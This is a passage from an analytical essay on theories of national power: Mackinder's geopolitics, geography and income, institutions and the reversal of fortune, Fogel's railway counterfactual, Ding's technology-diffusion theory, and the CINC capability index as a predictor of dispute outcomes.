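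Testing Mackinder's theory would require knowing how far the Soviet Union would have expanded if nobody had resisted, and nobody knows that. It is also unclear how much location shaped the policy of containment. George Kennan, the American diplomat most closely associated with the policy, argued in the late 1940s that five centres of industry mattered most because only they could produce modern weapons in quantity: the United States, Britain, the Rhineland and its neighbours, the Soviet Union, and Japan. In that view, Western Europe and Japan were worth defending for their factories, not their position on the edge of Eurasia.

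Mackinder also changed the boundaries of the Heartland several times, and later proposed a Western counterweight to it, which brought him closer to Spykman. In *The Geographical Pivot of History*, a critical reading of the 1904 lecture, Lacoste (2012) finds that the meaning of "heartland" changes even within the lecture. The formula remained popular despite these changes. During the Second World War, according to the New Statesman, an American propaganda film presented it as Hitler's step-by-step plan for world conquest. That dismayed Mackinder, but his book was soon back in print.

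In the discussion after the lecture, Leo Amery, a journalist who later became a cabinet minister, made a forecast that has proved more accurate than Mackinder's. He said that aircraft would join ships and railways, and that geographical position would then matter less than industry, invention and science. The Wright brothers had made their first powered flight less than six weeks earlier. By the 1960s missiles could reach any point in the Heartland in about half an hour.

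Mackinder himself wrote in 1919 that accumulated financial and industrial strength could outweigh most natural advantages. He gave the example of the Lancashire cotton industry, whose only natural advantages were coal and a moist climate. Other places could match these, but Lancashire had beaten all its competitors for a century "by virtue of momentum".

### Climate, coasts and income

Mackinder's economic forecast is easier to check than his military one because it can be tested across many countries, whereas there was only one Cold War. The great inland economy did not overtake the coasts. Mellinger, Sachs and Gallup (1999) calculated in *Climate, water navigability, and economic development* that temperate land near the sea or a sea-navigable waterway made up 8 percent of the world's inhabited area but produced 53 percent of its output. From the 1950s, companies also packed goods into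 standard steel containers that cranes could lift from ship to train or lorry, which cut h, the cost in his inequality that Mackinder thought would hold shipping back.

Gallup, Sachs and Mellinger (1999), in *Geography and Economic Development*, used statistics to make the broader case that geography shapes wealth. They compared the 150 countries that had more than a million people in 1995. Average income per head was $3,326 in tropical countries and $9,027 in non-tropical countries. Outside Western and Central Europe, it was $1,771 in landlocked countries and $5,567 in coastal ones.

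They proposed several reasons. Malaria and other diseases thrive in the tropics, and tropical farms produce 30 to 50 percent less than temperate ones from the same inputs. Remoteness also makes machinery expensive. In the simplest version of their model, an economy grows at the rate

g = sA/P − δ

where s is the share of income that people save, A the output from each unit of capital, P the price of machinery and δ the rate at which it wears out. Suppose that s is 20 percent, A is 0.5 and δ is 5 percent. With P at 1, the economy grows by 5 percent a year. If freight raises P to 1.25, the same savings buy fewer machines and growth falls to 3 percent. Insurance and freight added 3.6 percent to the cost of American imports in 1995 and 19.5 percent to those of sub-Saharan Africa.

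They then used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. Their factors were the share of a country's land in the tropics, the share of its people living within 100 kilometres of the coast, and its distance from the nearest of New York, Rotterdam and Tokyo. With the other two factors equal, a wholly tropical country had 50 percent of the income of a non-tropical one in 1950 and 37 percent in 1995. A different set of four factors (coastal population, freight costs, malaria, and oil and gas reserves) accounted for 69 percent of the variation in income among 83 countries.

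Gallup and colleagues warned that such associations are "hardly proof of causality". Rich countries can afford to get rid of malaria, so some of the association may reflect the effect of income on disease. Geography may also influence policy. A ruler whose country would grow quickly has a reason to keep taxes low and collect more later, while the ruler of a remote, slow-growing country gains more by taxing heavily now. Good locations and good policies would then occur together, making their effects hard to separate in a regression.

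*The Global Distribution of Economic Activity* (Henderson, Squires and colleagues, 2017) divided the world's land into about 240,000 squares, each some 28 kilometres across at the equator, and used satellite images to measure how much light each gave off at night. Twenty-four physical characteristics, including temperature, rainfall, soil and distance to the coast, explained 47 percent of the variation in light. Adding which country each square belonged to raised this by only 11 percentage points.

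That is striking for such a short list, but the result is mainly about where people live. Within a country, brightness depends mostly on population density, not on income per person. Geography explains why Egypt's Nile valley is far brighter than the desert beside it, but this doesn't make Egypt rich.

Henderson and colleagues also found that the value of a location depends on when a country developed. In countries that developed early, farming characteristics explained more than six times as much of the variation in night-time light as trade characteristics did. In countries that developed late, they explained only about one and a half times as much. Early developers built their cities near good farmland because moving food was expensive, and the cities stayed there after transport became cheap. Later developers could build on the coast from the start because transport was already cheap.

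### The reversal of fortune

In "Reversal of Fortune" (2002), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson used history to argue against geography as the explanation for national wealth. They reasoned that if a country's climate and position, which barely change, decide how rich it is, places that were rich in 1500 should be rich now. Nobody has income figures for 1500, so for 41 former European colonies they used the share of people living in towns, since only a productive region could feed many townspeople. For a larger group they used population density.

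They found the opposite pattern. Among former colonies, an urban share of the population 10 percentage points lower in 1500 was associated, on average, with about twice the income per head in 1995. The lands of the Aztecs, Incas and Mughals had been among the most prosperous, but they fell behind thinly settled North America and Australia. Contemporaries did not foresee this. *Tropics, Germs, and Crops* (2003) recalls that after the Seven Years' War the British seriously debated taking Guadeloupe rather than Canada from France.

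Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson attributed the reversal to institutions, the rules that govern property, courts and political power. Where Europeans found many people and an existing system of tribute, they took over that system and used it to extract labour and wealth. Where few people lived, they settled in large numbers and demanded secure property rights for themselves. The difference mattered most in the nineteenth century, when countries where many people could invest gained more from industry.

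One objection is that the same geography can have different effects at different times. Gallup and colleagues point out that early civilisations grew up in fertile river valleys, often far from the ocean, and that the advantage moved to the coasts when sea trade expanded. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson considered a version of this argument, in which new farming methods came to favour temperate land, and replied that the reversal came with industrialisation, too late for farming to explain it. *Development, Structure, and Transformation* (McCord and Sachs, 2013) maintains that geography affected development directly, not only through colonial institutions.

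Another objection is that the people changed. The wealth of the United States today comes largely from the descendants of immigrants, not of the people who lived there in 1500. In a 2014 article, Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman traced the ancestry of each country's present population instead of comparing places, and they found no reversal. Groups whose ancestors came from societies that were prosperous in 1500 still tended to be prosperous.

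### Why neighbouring places are not independent

A more basic problem affects the evidence on both sides. Imagine two valleys with ten villages each. The eastern valley has a slate quarry, so all its houses have slate roofs, while the western houses have thatch. The eastern villages are also richer, because a railway happens to run through them. A researcher who doesn't know about the railway finds that the ten slate villages are exactly the ten richest. If the 20 villages were independent of one another, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 184,756, and the researcher might conclude that slate roofs make people rich.

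But the villages in each valley share a quarry, a railway and almost everything else, so there are in effect only two observations, one per valley. One valley had to be richer, and the chance that it would be the one with slate was 1 in 2. Counting more villages in the same two valleys would make the result look stronger without adding evidence.

Countries and regions have the same problem, since neighbouring places tend to have similar climates, religions, colonial histories and incomes. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, showed how misleading this can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and generated two unrelated random patterns that varied smoothly from place to place, labelling one "Historical Variable" and the other "Modern Outcome". An ordinary regression found a relation between them that should arise by chance only once in 10,000 tries.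 Over many repetitions, 38 percent of runs passed the usual test of significance, which unrelated data should pass only about 5 percent of the time. The towns resembled their neighbours so closely that, for estimating an average, all 250 gave only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

Conley and Kelly re-examined 30 published studies that link modern outcomes to the distant past. They added controls for broad geographic patterns and compared a few large blocks of places, usually four, instead of treating each place as separate evidence. Only two of the 30 main results remained significant at the 5 percent level. The reversal of fortune was one of the results that lost significance. Its p-value, the probability of seeing a relation at least this strong if none existed, rose from 0.002 to 0.19 when they controlled for world region and distance from the equator, and to 0.80 under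 their full method.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly 2019) replaced the main historical factor with random patterns in 27 studies that use history to explain modern outcomes. In most of these studies, the random patterns often fitted the modern data better than the real history did.

The original theories could still be true despite this. With only four blocks, a real effect has to be large to show up, and Conley and Kelly say of history's influence that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". The problem affects the case for geography just as much, because the tropics, malaria and distance from rich markets also form large patches on the map. The coalfield study by Fernihough and O'Rourke is less vulnerable, since it compares each city with its own past and mostly with other cities in the same state. Even so, some other change that spread across the same regions after 1750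 could bias its results.

### Averages and contests

Korea allows a comparison without a regression. Until 1945 it was one country, with one language and a long coast. The Soviet Union and the United States then divided it along a line of latitude. The North had most of the heavy industry and hydroelectric power, and much of the coal. The South's central bank estimates that income per head is now nearly thirty times as high in the South. Gallup and colleagues acknowledged that North Korea, which is temperate and coastal, was well placed but failed to thrive. In their regression for non-tropical countries, a socialist economy lowered income per head by about $10,000, roughly twice the loss from being landlocked.

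The two Koreas show that a favourable location is not sufficient for wealth, and that countries with similar locations can differ greatly in wealth within two generations. The comparison cannot establish how much institutions matter in general, because it covers only one pair of countries, and they also differed in their allies, their trade and the sanctions they faced.

Mackinder foresaw that sea powers and land powers would meet in Korea, and his map was a good guide to where the Cold War's front lines would run, though not to which side would prosper. Geography works best for explaining averages over long periods, such as why most people live near coasts and why landlocked countries tend to be poorer.

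Mackinder considered it a strength that geographical factors were "more nearly constant than the human", but a constant factor cannot by itself explain changes in a country's power. Russia held much the same territory when it lost to Japan in 1905, when it took Berlin in 1945 and when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

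## Three industrial revolutions and the claim that the leading innovator wins

Theories of power based on technology can explain change more easily than Mackinder's map could, because new industries appear every few decades and the country that leads in one may not lead in the next. Scholars of international relations have mostly relied on the idea of a leading sector, a new, fast-growing industry such as cotton textiles. The state that dominates this industry is said to gain an economic lead.

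### From a new industry to a new great power

The American economist W. W. Rostow made leading sectors central to the study of growth. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he argued that an economy "takes off" when a few industries grow fast enough to pull others along. He dated the American take-off to between 1843 and 1860 and considered the railways decisive.

The political scientists George Modelski and William Thompson applied the idea to world politics. In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996) they traced a line of leading economies from Genoa and Venice through Portugal and the Dutch Republic to Britain and the United States. Thompson had earlier found that the output of leading sectors, such as civilian jet airframes from 1950 to 1990, moved together with the growth of the leading economies.

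In this theory, the leading innovator gains through monopoly profit. Suppose a country's mills can spin a pound of yarn for 6 pence, while foreign hand spinners cannot sell it for less than 10. The mills can charge almost 10 until foreigners copy the machines and the price falls towards 6. Until then, the country earns nearly 4 pence on every pound it exports. Ding's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), compares this national pattern to the life cycle of a single firm's product. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy described how differences in growth and technology shift the economic balance between states, and how the political and military balance gradually follows.

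A government that believes this theory will support its best scientists, try to be first in the next big industry and stop its inventions from leaking abroad.

The evidence for the theory was mostly correlation. Modelski and Thompson wrote that they could not yet measure how much their chosen sectors contributed to the wealth of the leading powers. Scholars also disagree about which sectors to count. Ding compared five major works, which together named 15 leading sectors from the three industrial revolutions. Only cotton textiles and chemicals appeared in all five. Some writers require a leading sector to spend heavily on research, which would exclude cotton, the standard example.

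### Could America have grown without railways?

In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel tested the belief that American growth in the nineteenth century had depended on railways, the most famous leading sector. Most historians at the time took this belief for granted, and Fogel called it the "axiom of indispensability". Lance Davis, an economic historian who reviewed the book decades later, recalls that Fogel had expected to confirm it.

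Fogel began by pointing out that the spread of railways did not prove their value. If trains had been slightly cheaper than canal boats and otherwise identical, every shipper would have switched to them, and the country would have gained only the small difference in price. To measure the gain, he introduced the social saving, the extra amount that society would have to pay to do the same things without an innovation:

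Social saving = (P₀ − P₁) × Q₁

Here P₁ is the price with the innovation, P₀ the price without it, and Q₁ the quantity people bought once they had it. If a million people pay $8 for something that would otherwise cost $10, the social saving is $2 million. Clark and Jacks's estimates of what Britain would have lost without coal have the same form.

The result depends heavily on P₀, which is a counterfactual. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, reports that if horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, railways would have saved the United States more than a third of its national income in 1890. But the country also had cheap transport by river and canal.

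Fogel first considered the long-distance trade in wheat, corn, beef and pork from the Midwest to the East and South. He estimated each region's surplus or shortage and compared the cost of rail and water on a sample of 30 of the 825 possible routes. He then accounted for the drawbacks of water transport, including lost cargoes, slower journeys and canals that froze in winter. The saving from rail came to 0.6 percent of national output, and would have been only 1.3 percent if the railways had charged nothing. Davis notes one flaw, which is that Fogel set out a mathematical method for finding the cheapest routes but assumed the answer instead of solving it.

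The saving on trips from the farm to the local market was harder to estimate, because many farms were far from water. Charging all their crops at wagon rates would overstate it, since a railway cannot be worth more to a field than the crops the field produces. Fogel therefore also estimated the value of the land that farmers would have abandoned without railways. Three-quarters of that lost value was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas. He then used topographical maps to plan 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, that would have covered their costs if nobody had built railways. With these canals and better roads, the saving from railways on local farm trade was about 1 percent of output.

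Fogel extended his figures roughly to all other freight, though not to passengers, and concluded that railways saved at most 4.7 percent of national output in 1890. Davis sums up the book's conclusion by saying that without railways the country would have reached its 1 January 1890 income per head by 31 March. That delay is too short for the upper estimate. If income per head grows by 2 percent a year, three months' growth is half a percent, which matches the saving on long-distance farm trade alone. A loss of 4.7 percent would have taken more than two years to make up.

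Fogel also tested Rostow's claim that the railways' purchases had made them a leading sector. Between 1840 and 1860 those purchases accounted for 17 percent of the growth in iron output and less than 3 percent of the change in manufacturing as a whole. The economic historian Douglass North had noted that makers of iron stoves added as much value in 1860 as makers of iron rails. Davis remarks that explaining the iron industry by stoves would make as much sense as explaining it by railways.

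Critics found errors in both directions. The formula overstates the gain by assuming that people would have bought the same quantity at the old price. Suppose the price of a journey falls from 2 to 1 and the number of journeys doubles from a half to 1. The formula gives a social saving of (2 − 1) × 1 = 1. But travellers who only started to travel at the lower price valued their journeys at less than 2, so the true gain, the area under the demand curve between the two prices, is the integral of 1/P from 1 to 2, or about 0.69. Fogel accepted this criticism. Applying the same kind of demand to American farm freight cuts the saving by 28 percent, which makes railways look even less important.

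Other critics thought the estimate was too low. Paul David, an economic historian, argued that cheap transport lets firms grow larger and cut their own costs, and that this might make the benefits ten times as large. Leunig agrees in principle but notes that David gave no examples. Leunig's own example is Sears, a mail-order company with a 786-page catalogue in 1897, which could not have delivered its goods by canal. Social saving also cannot measure how railways changed the structure of the economy, for example by moving workers from farms to factories. Fogel priced only freight, so he left out any military benefits of railways.

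The method suited the question of whether railways were indispensable, because a small upper estimate is enough to refute the claim that they were. The result does not show that railways were unimportant, and it comes from a country with unusually good waterways. Fogel was explaining growth in one country, not why one country overtook another. A gain of 4.7 percent that rivals did not share could matter a great deal between states of similar strength.

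### Diffusion instead of invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, developed a theory of how countries overtake one another in his thesis and then in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Microsoft and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak have taken notice of the book, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the introduction to a podcast by political scientists.

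Ding's theory is about general-purpose technologies, which are technologies that engineers can keep improving, that many industries can use, and that become more useful when people invent other things to go with them. Their diffusion, or spread among possible users, takes a long time because each industry has to reorganise itself.

Electricity in factories is the standard example of a technology whose benefits came slowly. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts that ran to every machine. At first, factory owners installed electric motors that each drove a group of machines, and changed little else. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory floor. Ding said in a 2025 interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE, *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, that the United States took about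 four decades to get the full benefit of the electric dynamo.

The two theories therefore make different predictions.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When a technology matters most | Soon after its invention, before rivals copy it | Decades later, when many industries have adapted to it |
| What gives a country its lead | Inventing first and keeping the profits | Using the technology more widely than its rivals |
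| Where productivity rises | In one or two new industries | Across much of the economy |
| Which institutions help most | Top research centres and protection of secrets | Schools that train large numbers of ordinary engineers |

For each of three industrial revolutions, Ding derived opposing predictions from these rows and compared them with the historical record. He used industry growth rates, export figures, how quickly countries adopted machines, and lists of important inventions by country.

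### Britain overtakes France and the Netherlands

Leading-sector theorists attribute Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 to cotton textiles, while Ding attributes it to the slow spread of iron machinery through many trades. Part of his evidence, as the Foundation for American Innovation's favourable review *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) explains, is that British industrial output and productivity did not begin their steep rise until decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame, the machines that transformed cotton spinning.

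Ding also points out that France and the Netherlands could copy British machines, but Britain had more mechanics who could install, repair and adapt them. Many of these mechanics learned from evening lectures and at mechanics' institutes, which taught working men applied science. Ding told ECIPE that this broad technical literacy mattered more than famous inventors such as James Watt. He rejects coal as the deciding factor, arguing that the Dutch already had cheap access to it when iron machinery began to spread. But the Dutch paid roughly London prices for coal, well above those in the factory districts.

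The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. An industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy and grows by 10 percent a year adds only 0.1 percentage points to national growth, so even a true leading sector needs decades to change national totals. Clark and Jacks also estimated that cotton's contribution to output per head was very large for one industry. Britain led the world in both cotton and the use of machinery, so either theory would have predicted its rise.

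### The United States overtakes Britain, and Germany does not

The second case covers 1870 to 1914. Chemicals was the most scientific industry of the time, and Germany dominated it, especially in synthetic dyes. Ambitious American chemists went to German universities for their doctorates. Yet Ding points out that Germany never overtook Britain in total factor productivity, meaning output relative to all the labour and capital used, while the United States did.

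Ding explains the American rise mainly by interchangeable manufacture, the use of machine tools to make parts so alike that any of them fits any unit of the same product. No single country had a monopoly on inventing machine tools, but American firms applied them to sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Ding, describes this wide use as the source of the country's productivity advantage. Colleges founded with federal land grants, and not only a few elite universities, trained practical mechanical engineers across the country.

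Electricity, the most famous general-purpose technology, plays little part in this explanation. In the thesis, Ding concludes that electricity and chemicals had only begun to spread around 1900 and could not account for most of America's rise. This fits his theory that such technologies take decades to matter, and it also shows how much the result depends on which technology one picks.

The German comparison is good evidence that dominance in a leading sector is not sufficient for economic leadership, but its weakness is that whether Germany overtook Britain depends on the measure. The summary of Ding's thesis describes the case as "America and Germany's overtaking of Britain", although he told ECIPE in 2025 that Germany never overtook Britain in productivity. By 1913 Germany was ahead of Britain in steel and in total manufacturing. A scholar who measures power by industrial output would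 conclude that Germany rose too, and could credit chemicals with some of that rise. The United States was also the world's largest steel producer by then, and steel is on several lists of leading sectors.

### Japan's challenge in the 1980s

In the third case, no country overtook the United States. American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan would use its dominance in consumer electronics and semiconductors to become the leading economic power, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), a review of Ding's book in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. The journalist David Halberstam wrote in 1983 that Japan's industrial rise was America's hardest challenge for the rest of the century. Henry Kissinger warned in the *Washington Post* that Japan would eventually convert its economic strength into military power. In one poll from the late 1980s, more Americans worried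 about Japan than about the Soviet threat to national security.

These fears were reasonable under the leading-sector theory, because Japan had captured a large share of the new, fast-growing industries. Its total factor productivity reached about 90 percent of the American level but stopped catching up in the 1990s.

Ding's explanation is that Japan made computer components but used computers less than the United States did. The gap widened during the 1990s, especially in services. American universities were free to design new courses and built up computer science as a discipline, and the United States attracted foreign students and engineers. Japan's more centralised system created a few excellent centres but did not train enough software engineers to spread computers through the economy.

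In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the book in the journal *Asia Policy*, David Kang, a scholar of East Asia, proposed the simpler explanation that Japan could never have matched the United States because its population was much smaller. Ding replied that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its GDP per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 percent.

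The figures of 85 percent for GDP per head and 71 percent for total GDP cannot both be in the same prices. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so 85 percent of American GDP per head would make Japan's economy about 43 percent as large as America's. The 71 percent figure reflects market exchange rates at a time when the yen was very strong. Measured by purchasing power, Japan was much further from matching the American economy than Ding's reply suggests. But Ding set out to explain productivity, and population cannot explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up.

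Kang's second argument does concern productivity. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97 percent a year between 1990 and 2019, which he blames on complacency and delayed economic reform. ChinaTalk quotes Ding as agreeing that the slow growth had several causes, including fiscal and monetary policy. Japan's stock and property prices had collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and companies in a slump buy fewer computers and put off reorganising their offices. The slow spread of computers may therefore have been partly a result of the slow growth.

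### Can three cases separate the theories?

Ding's cases weaken the leading-sector theory more than they support his own. Germany in chemicals and Japan in electronics show that a country can dominate a celebrated new industry without becoming the most productive economy. In the same roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen find the Japanese case especially useful because the expected outcome didn't happen. Countries that are first in a new industry may also tend to spread its technology widely, as Britain did, and only a case where a country did one without the other can show which one matters.

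Testing diffusion in the same way would require a great power that led in diffusion but still fell behind, and none of the three cases includes one. In each case, the country that used the technology most widely was also the most productive at the end, as the theory predicts, but three successes are few when many other things also favoured Britain and the United States. Wei and Solingen add that top diffusers do not always become dominant powers, and they ask whether wars or political ambition might cause technology to spread instead of the other way round.

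The thesis leaves the Soviet Union, a possible fourth case, out of its main test because the country did not lead in any of the candidate sectors or technologies, so it could not have shown which theory was better. The Soviet Union spent heavily on research, trained very large numbers of scientists and launched the first satellite in 1957. But Ding told ChinaTalk that its planned economy could not spread new techniques, a weakness the CIA had already noted in 1969. The country also had many other weaknesses that could explain its failure.

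### Coding the cases after the result

Ding knew which countries had risen before choosing the cases and deciding which technologies mattered in each. This creates two separate risks.

One objection to Ding's evidence is that he selected cases by their outcome. He chose Britain and the United States because a technological revolution and a change of economic leadership both took place, and he left out the rise of the Dutch Republic because he saw no technological revolution behind it. Cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often technology changes the balance of power. Ding answers that he wanted to find out how technological change leads to a change in leadership, not how often, and that most randomly chosen cases would contain no such change to study. He also chose cases that leading-sector theorists regard as their best examples, which made the test harder for his own theory.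 This is a good defence of using the three cases to study the mechanism, but not of using them to predict how likely a future transition is.

The second risk is that the factor is chosen after the outcome is known. Scholars disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Ding cites a review of 11 studies that listed 26 such technologies between them, but only steam, electricity and information technology appeared in all 11. A historian who knows that the United States won can search such a list for a technology that Americans used widely. To limit this freedom, Ding started from technologies that other scholars had named, applied fixed criteria and checked some choices against patent data. His criteria exclude cars, for example, because they have too few different uses. He traced rival technologies as well as the one he preferred. These precautions make deliberate cherry-picking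 unlikely, but they don't remove hindsight, since his choice for the American case, interchangeable manufacture, was not one of the three technologies on every list.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whose summary of the leading-sector view Ding quotes, was persuaded that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors. But he called Ding's argument "purely retrospective in its utility", saying that nobody can tell in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose. Ding replied that researchers can identify them early, though imperfectly. One method counts how many classes of technology appear among the patents that mention a new invention.

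The institutions raise a similar problem. Wei and Solingen wanted Ding to say beforehand which kinds of schools and training would work, instead of inferring it from the countries that succeeded. Ding conceded that he had not done this. The institutions changed from evening lectures for mechanics to university degrees in computer science, but he argues that they all served to give many people the engineering skills that a new technology needs. That answer is reasonable, but in a country that has already succeeded, it is easier to find something that served this function than to find a particular institution. A statistical chapter in the book helps by testing, across a larger group of countries, whether training in software engineering goes with wider use of computers. It does not test whether wider use leads to national power.

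### Is diffusion a new single factor?

Ding says he is not fully explaining why Britain became a great power. He told ECIPE that he was asking the narrower question of how technology drove Britain's rise, assuming it did. But he also said that if he had to pick one variable on which the rise and fall of nations depended, it would be economic productivity. His argument is that training leads to diffusion, diffusion to productivity, and productivity to power.

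The middle step is nearly true by definition. A country that uses better machines in most of its industries will usually produce more per worker, so it is not very surprising that the most productive country also used the new technology most widely. Causation may also run the other way, because firms in rich countries with high wages gain more from replacing labour with machines. Fogel's warning about railways applies too, since a technology can spread everywhere and still be only slightly better than what it replaced. Ding recognises part of this problem when he separates intensive use from publicity, such as a hospital announcing that it has adopted a chatbot without changing how anyone works. Victor Seow, a historian of technology, asks who decides what counts as successful adoption, since governments tend to overstate it.

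Ding examines the last step, from productivity to power, least. Like Kennedy, he assumes that economic leadership comes first and military and political influence later. The United States had the most productive economy in 1913 but only a small army, and it took two world wars to turn its productivity into military power. Drezner complains that the book leaves out politics. He says that governments make few choices in it, and that even a successful technology creates losers who may try to stop it. Ding answered that his job was to explain how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of powers, and that policy was up to policymakers.

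Ding's theory is therefore a single-factor theory only in a limited sense. It gives one factor priority over the other ways that technology can change relative productivity, and it applies only to countries that are already large and advanced. A small rich country such as Switzerland can use every new technology and never become a great power. The theory is still more useful than saying that many things matter, because evidence could prove it wrong. Ding forecast in 2025 that AI would not have a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts it first. He also expects the United States to lead China in using AI, partly because by his count it had 159 universities that could train ordinary AI engineers to a basic standard and China had 29.

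## An index of national power tested against war outcomes

Researchers who study war have tested something close to the last step in Ding's argument, from productivity to power, by checking whether the side with more resources won. Most use the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the American political scientist J. David Singer devised in the 1960s. CINC averages six resources, so it ought to be a good alternative to single-factor theories. A Google Scholar search for "CINC score" finds about 1,200 works from 2000 to 2025, according to *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook.

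### Six shares and an average

The six components are military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel output, urban population and total population. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set from an academic project on the causes of war, gives them for every state and year from 1816 to 2022. For each year, the project adds up a component across all states and divides each state's figure by the total. A country with 1.2 million of the world's 20 million soldiers has a share of 0.06. The score is the average of the state's six shares:

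CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A state with all the world's soldiers, steel and people would score 1 on the index. The highest score on record is the United States' in 1945, according to *cow_nmc* in the documentation for peacesciencer, a software package that conflict researchers use.

To compare two states, researchers usually divide one state's score by the sum of both:

Capability ratio of A to B = CINC_A / (CINC_A + CINC_B)

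A ratio of 0.5 means the two are equal. Suppose state A is poor and populous, while state B is rich and small.

| Share of world total | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Military personnel | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Energy use | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Iron and steel output | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Urban population | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total population | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| CINC (average) | 0.04 | 0.02 |

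A's ratio is 0.04 / 0.06, or about 0.67, which makes A look twice as strong as B, even though B spends six times as much on its forces and 36 times as much per soldier. Real scores can be just as odd. In 2007 China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142. The United States spent several times as much on its military, but China had more than four times as many people and made about five times as much steel.

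The equal weights are a convention, as the project's researchers acknowledged. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) states that they wanted to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of capability, not to build "the most comprehensive predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis, or war". They left out location because its value depends on which two states one compares. They also left out political institutions and leaders' competence, which they thought affected how efficiently a state uses its capabilities. CINC therefore measures the resources a state has, not how efficiently it uses them.

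The index is also sensitive to mistakes. An early release listed Russia as having 15.2 million military personnel in 2000, when the correct figure was about 1 million. Correcting that one entry cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

### Predicting how disputes end

CINC's creators may not have meant it to predict who wins, but many scholars use the capability ratio for that purpose. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the ratio on the outcomes of militarised disputes. In the Correlates of War data, these are cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The disputes range from brief border incidents to world wars, and most end without a winner.

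A forecasting model must face cases that it has not seen, because any sufficiently flexible model can fit the cases used to build it. In the standard procedure, called cross-validation, researchers split the disputes into groups, often ten. They fit the model to nine groups and use it to give a probability to each possible result in the tenth, then repeat the exercise until they have tested every group. A common penalty for each forecast is

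Penalty = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If it gave a stalemate a probability of 0.8 and there was a stalemate, the penalty is 0.22. If it gave the actual result a probability of only 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. The average penalty means little by itself, since someone who always forecasts a probable stalemate will do fairly well. Researchers therefore compare it with the penalty of a guesser who knows nothing about the two states and gives each result the frequency it has had in the past.

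Carroll and Kenkel found that the capability ratio was "barely better than random guessing". They then built a new measure from the same data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. They gave the six components to a set of machine-learning models as separate inputs, rather than averaging them, and combined the models' results. The DOE score is the estimated probability that A would win a dispute with B. It predicted outcomes about ten times as well as the capability ratio.

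That could still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the ratio removed 2 percent of the guesser's penalty, for example, a measure ten times as good would remove 20 percent. But since both measures use the same data, the resources must contain information that the ratio loses. In the example above, A scores 0.04 and B 0.02. Two other states whose shares were 0.04 and 0.02 in every component would have the same ratio, although a contest between them would be very different. A model that uses the components separately can account for, say, a large army counting for less when its country spends little on each soldier.

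The ratio may predict poorly because states choose their disputes. A weak state that is certain to lose will often give way before anyone threatens force, so the most one-sided contests never enter the data. In the remaining pairs, the outcome was uncertain enough for both sides to risk a dispute, so any measure of resources will predict less well than it would across all pairs of states. This is a good reason not to conclude that resources hardly matter in world politics. It cannot fully explain the ratio's poor predictions, however, because the DOE score did much better on the same disputes.

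The choice of measure can also change what researchers conclude about the causes of war. Carroll and Kenkel used DOE scores to repeat a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues. They found, as the original study had not, that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from existing arrangements had most of the power. They also replaced the ratio in 18 other analyses, and in most of them the new score fitted the data better, including data not used to build the models.

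This seems to conflict with *The Balance of Power and War*, which compared many measures of power and found that they correlate strongly, so switching between them rarely makes a very large difference. Both findings can be true. Any sensible measure puts the United States near the top of some 200 states and Tuvalu near the bottom, which is enough for a high correlation. But researchers on war care mostly about pairs of rivals close in strength, and measures that correlate strongly across all states can still disagree about which rival is stronger.

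The same chapter shows that even with one measure, results depend on how a researcher sets up the data. It uses CINC ratios from 1816 to 2014 in two analyses. In the first, which looked at who starts confrontations, a state was more likely to start one the stronger it was relative to the other state in the pair. This fits the theory that a balance of power keeps the peace. In the second, which looked only at whether a pair had a confrontation at all, unequal pairs had fewer, which fits the rival theory that equality is dangerous. Both results can be true if unequal pairs seldom fight but the stronger side usually starts it when they do. But a researcher who ran only one of the analyses could easily have claimed support for one theory. In both analyses, the balance of power made a negligible difference to the probability of conflict.

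### Beckley's measure of net resources

The DOE score is hard to interpret because it comes from a combination of models, not a formula that a reader can check by hand. The American political scientist Michael Beckley proposed a much simpler measure in *The Power of Nations* (2018), an article he developed into the book *Unrivaled*. He multiplied a country's GDP by its GDP per person, a formula he took from the economic historian Paul Bairoch.

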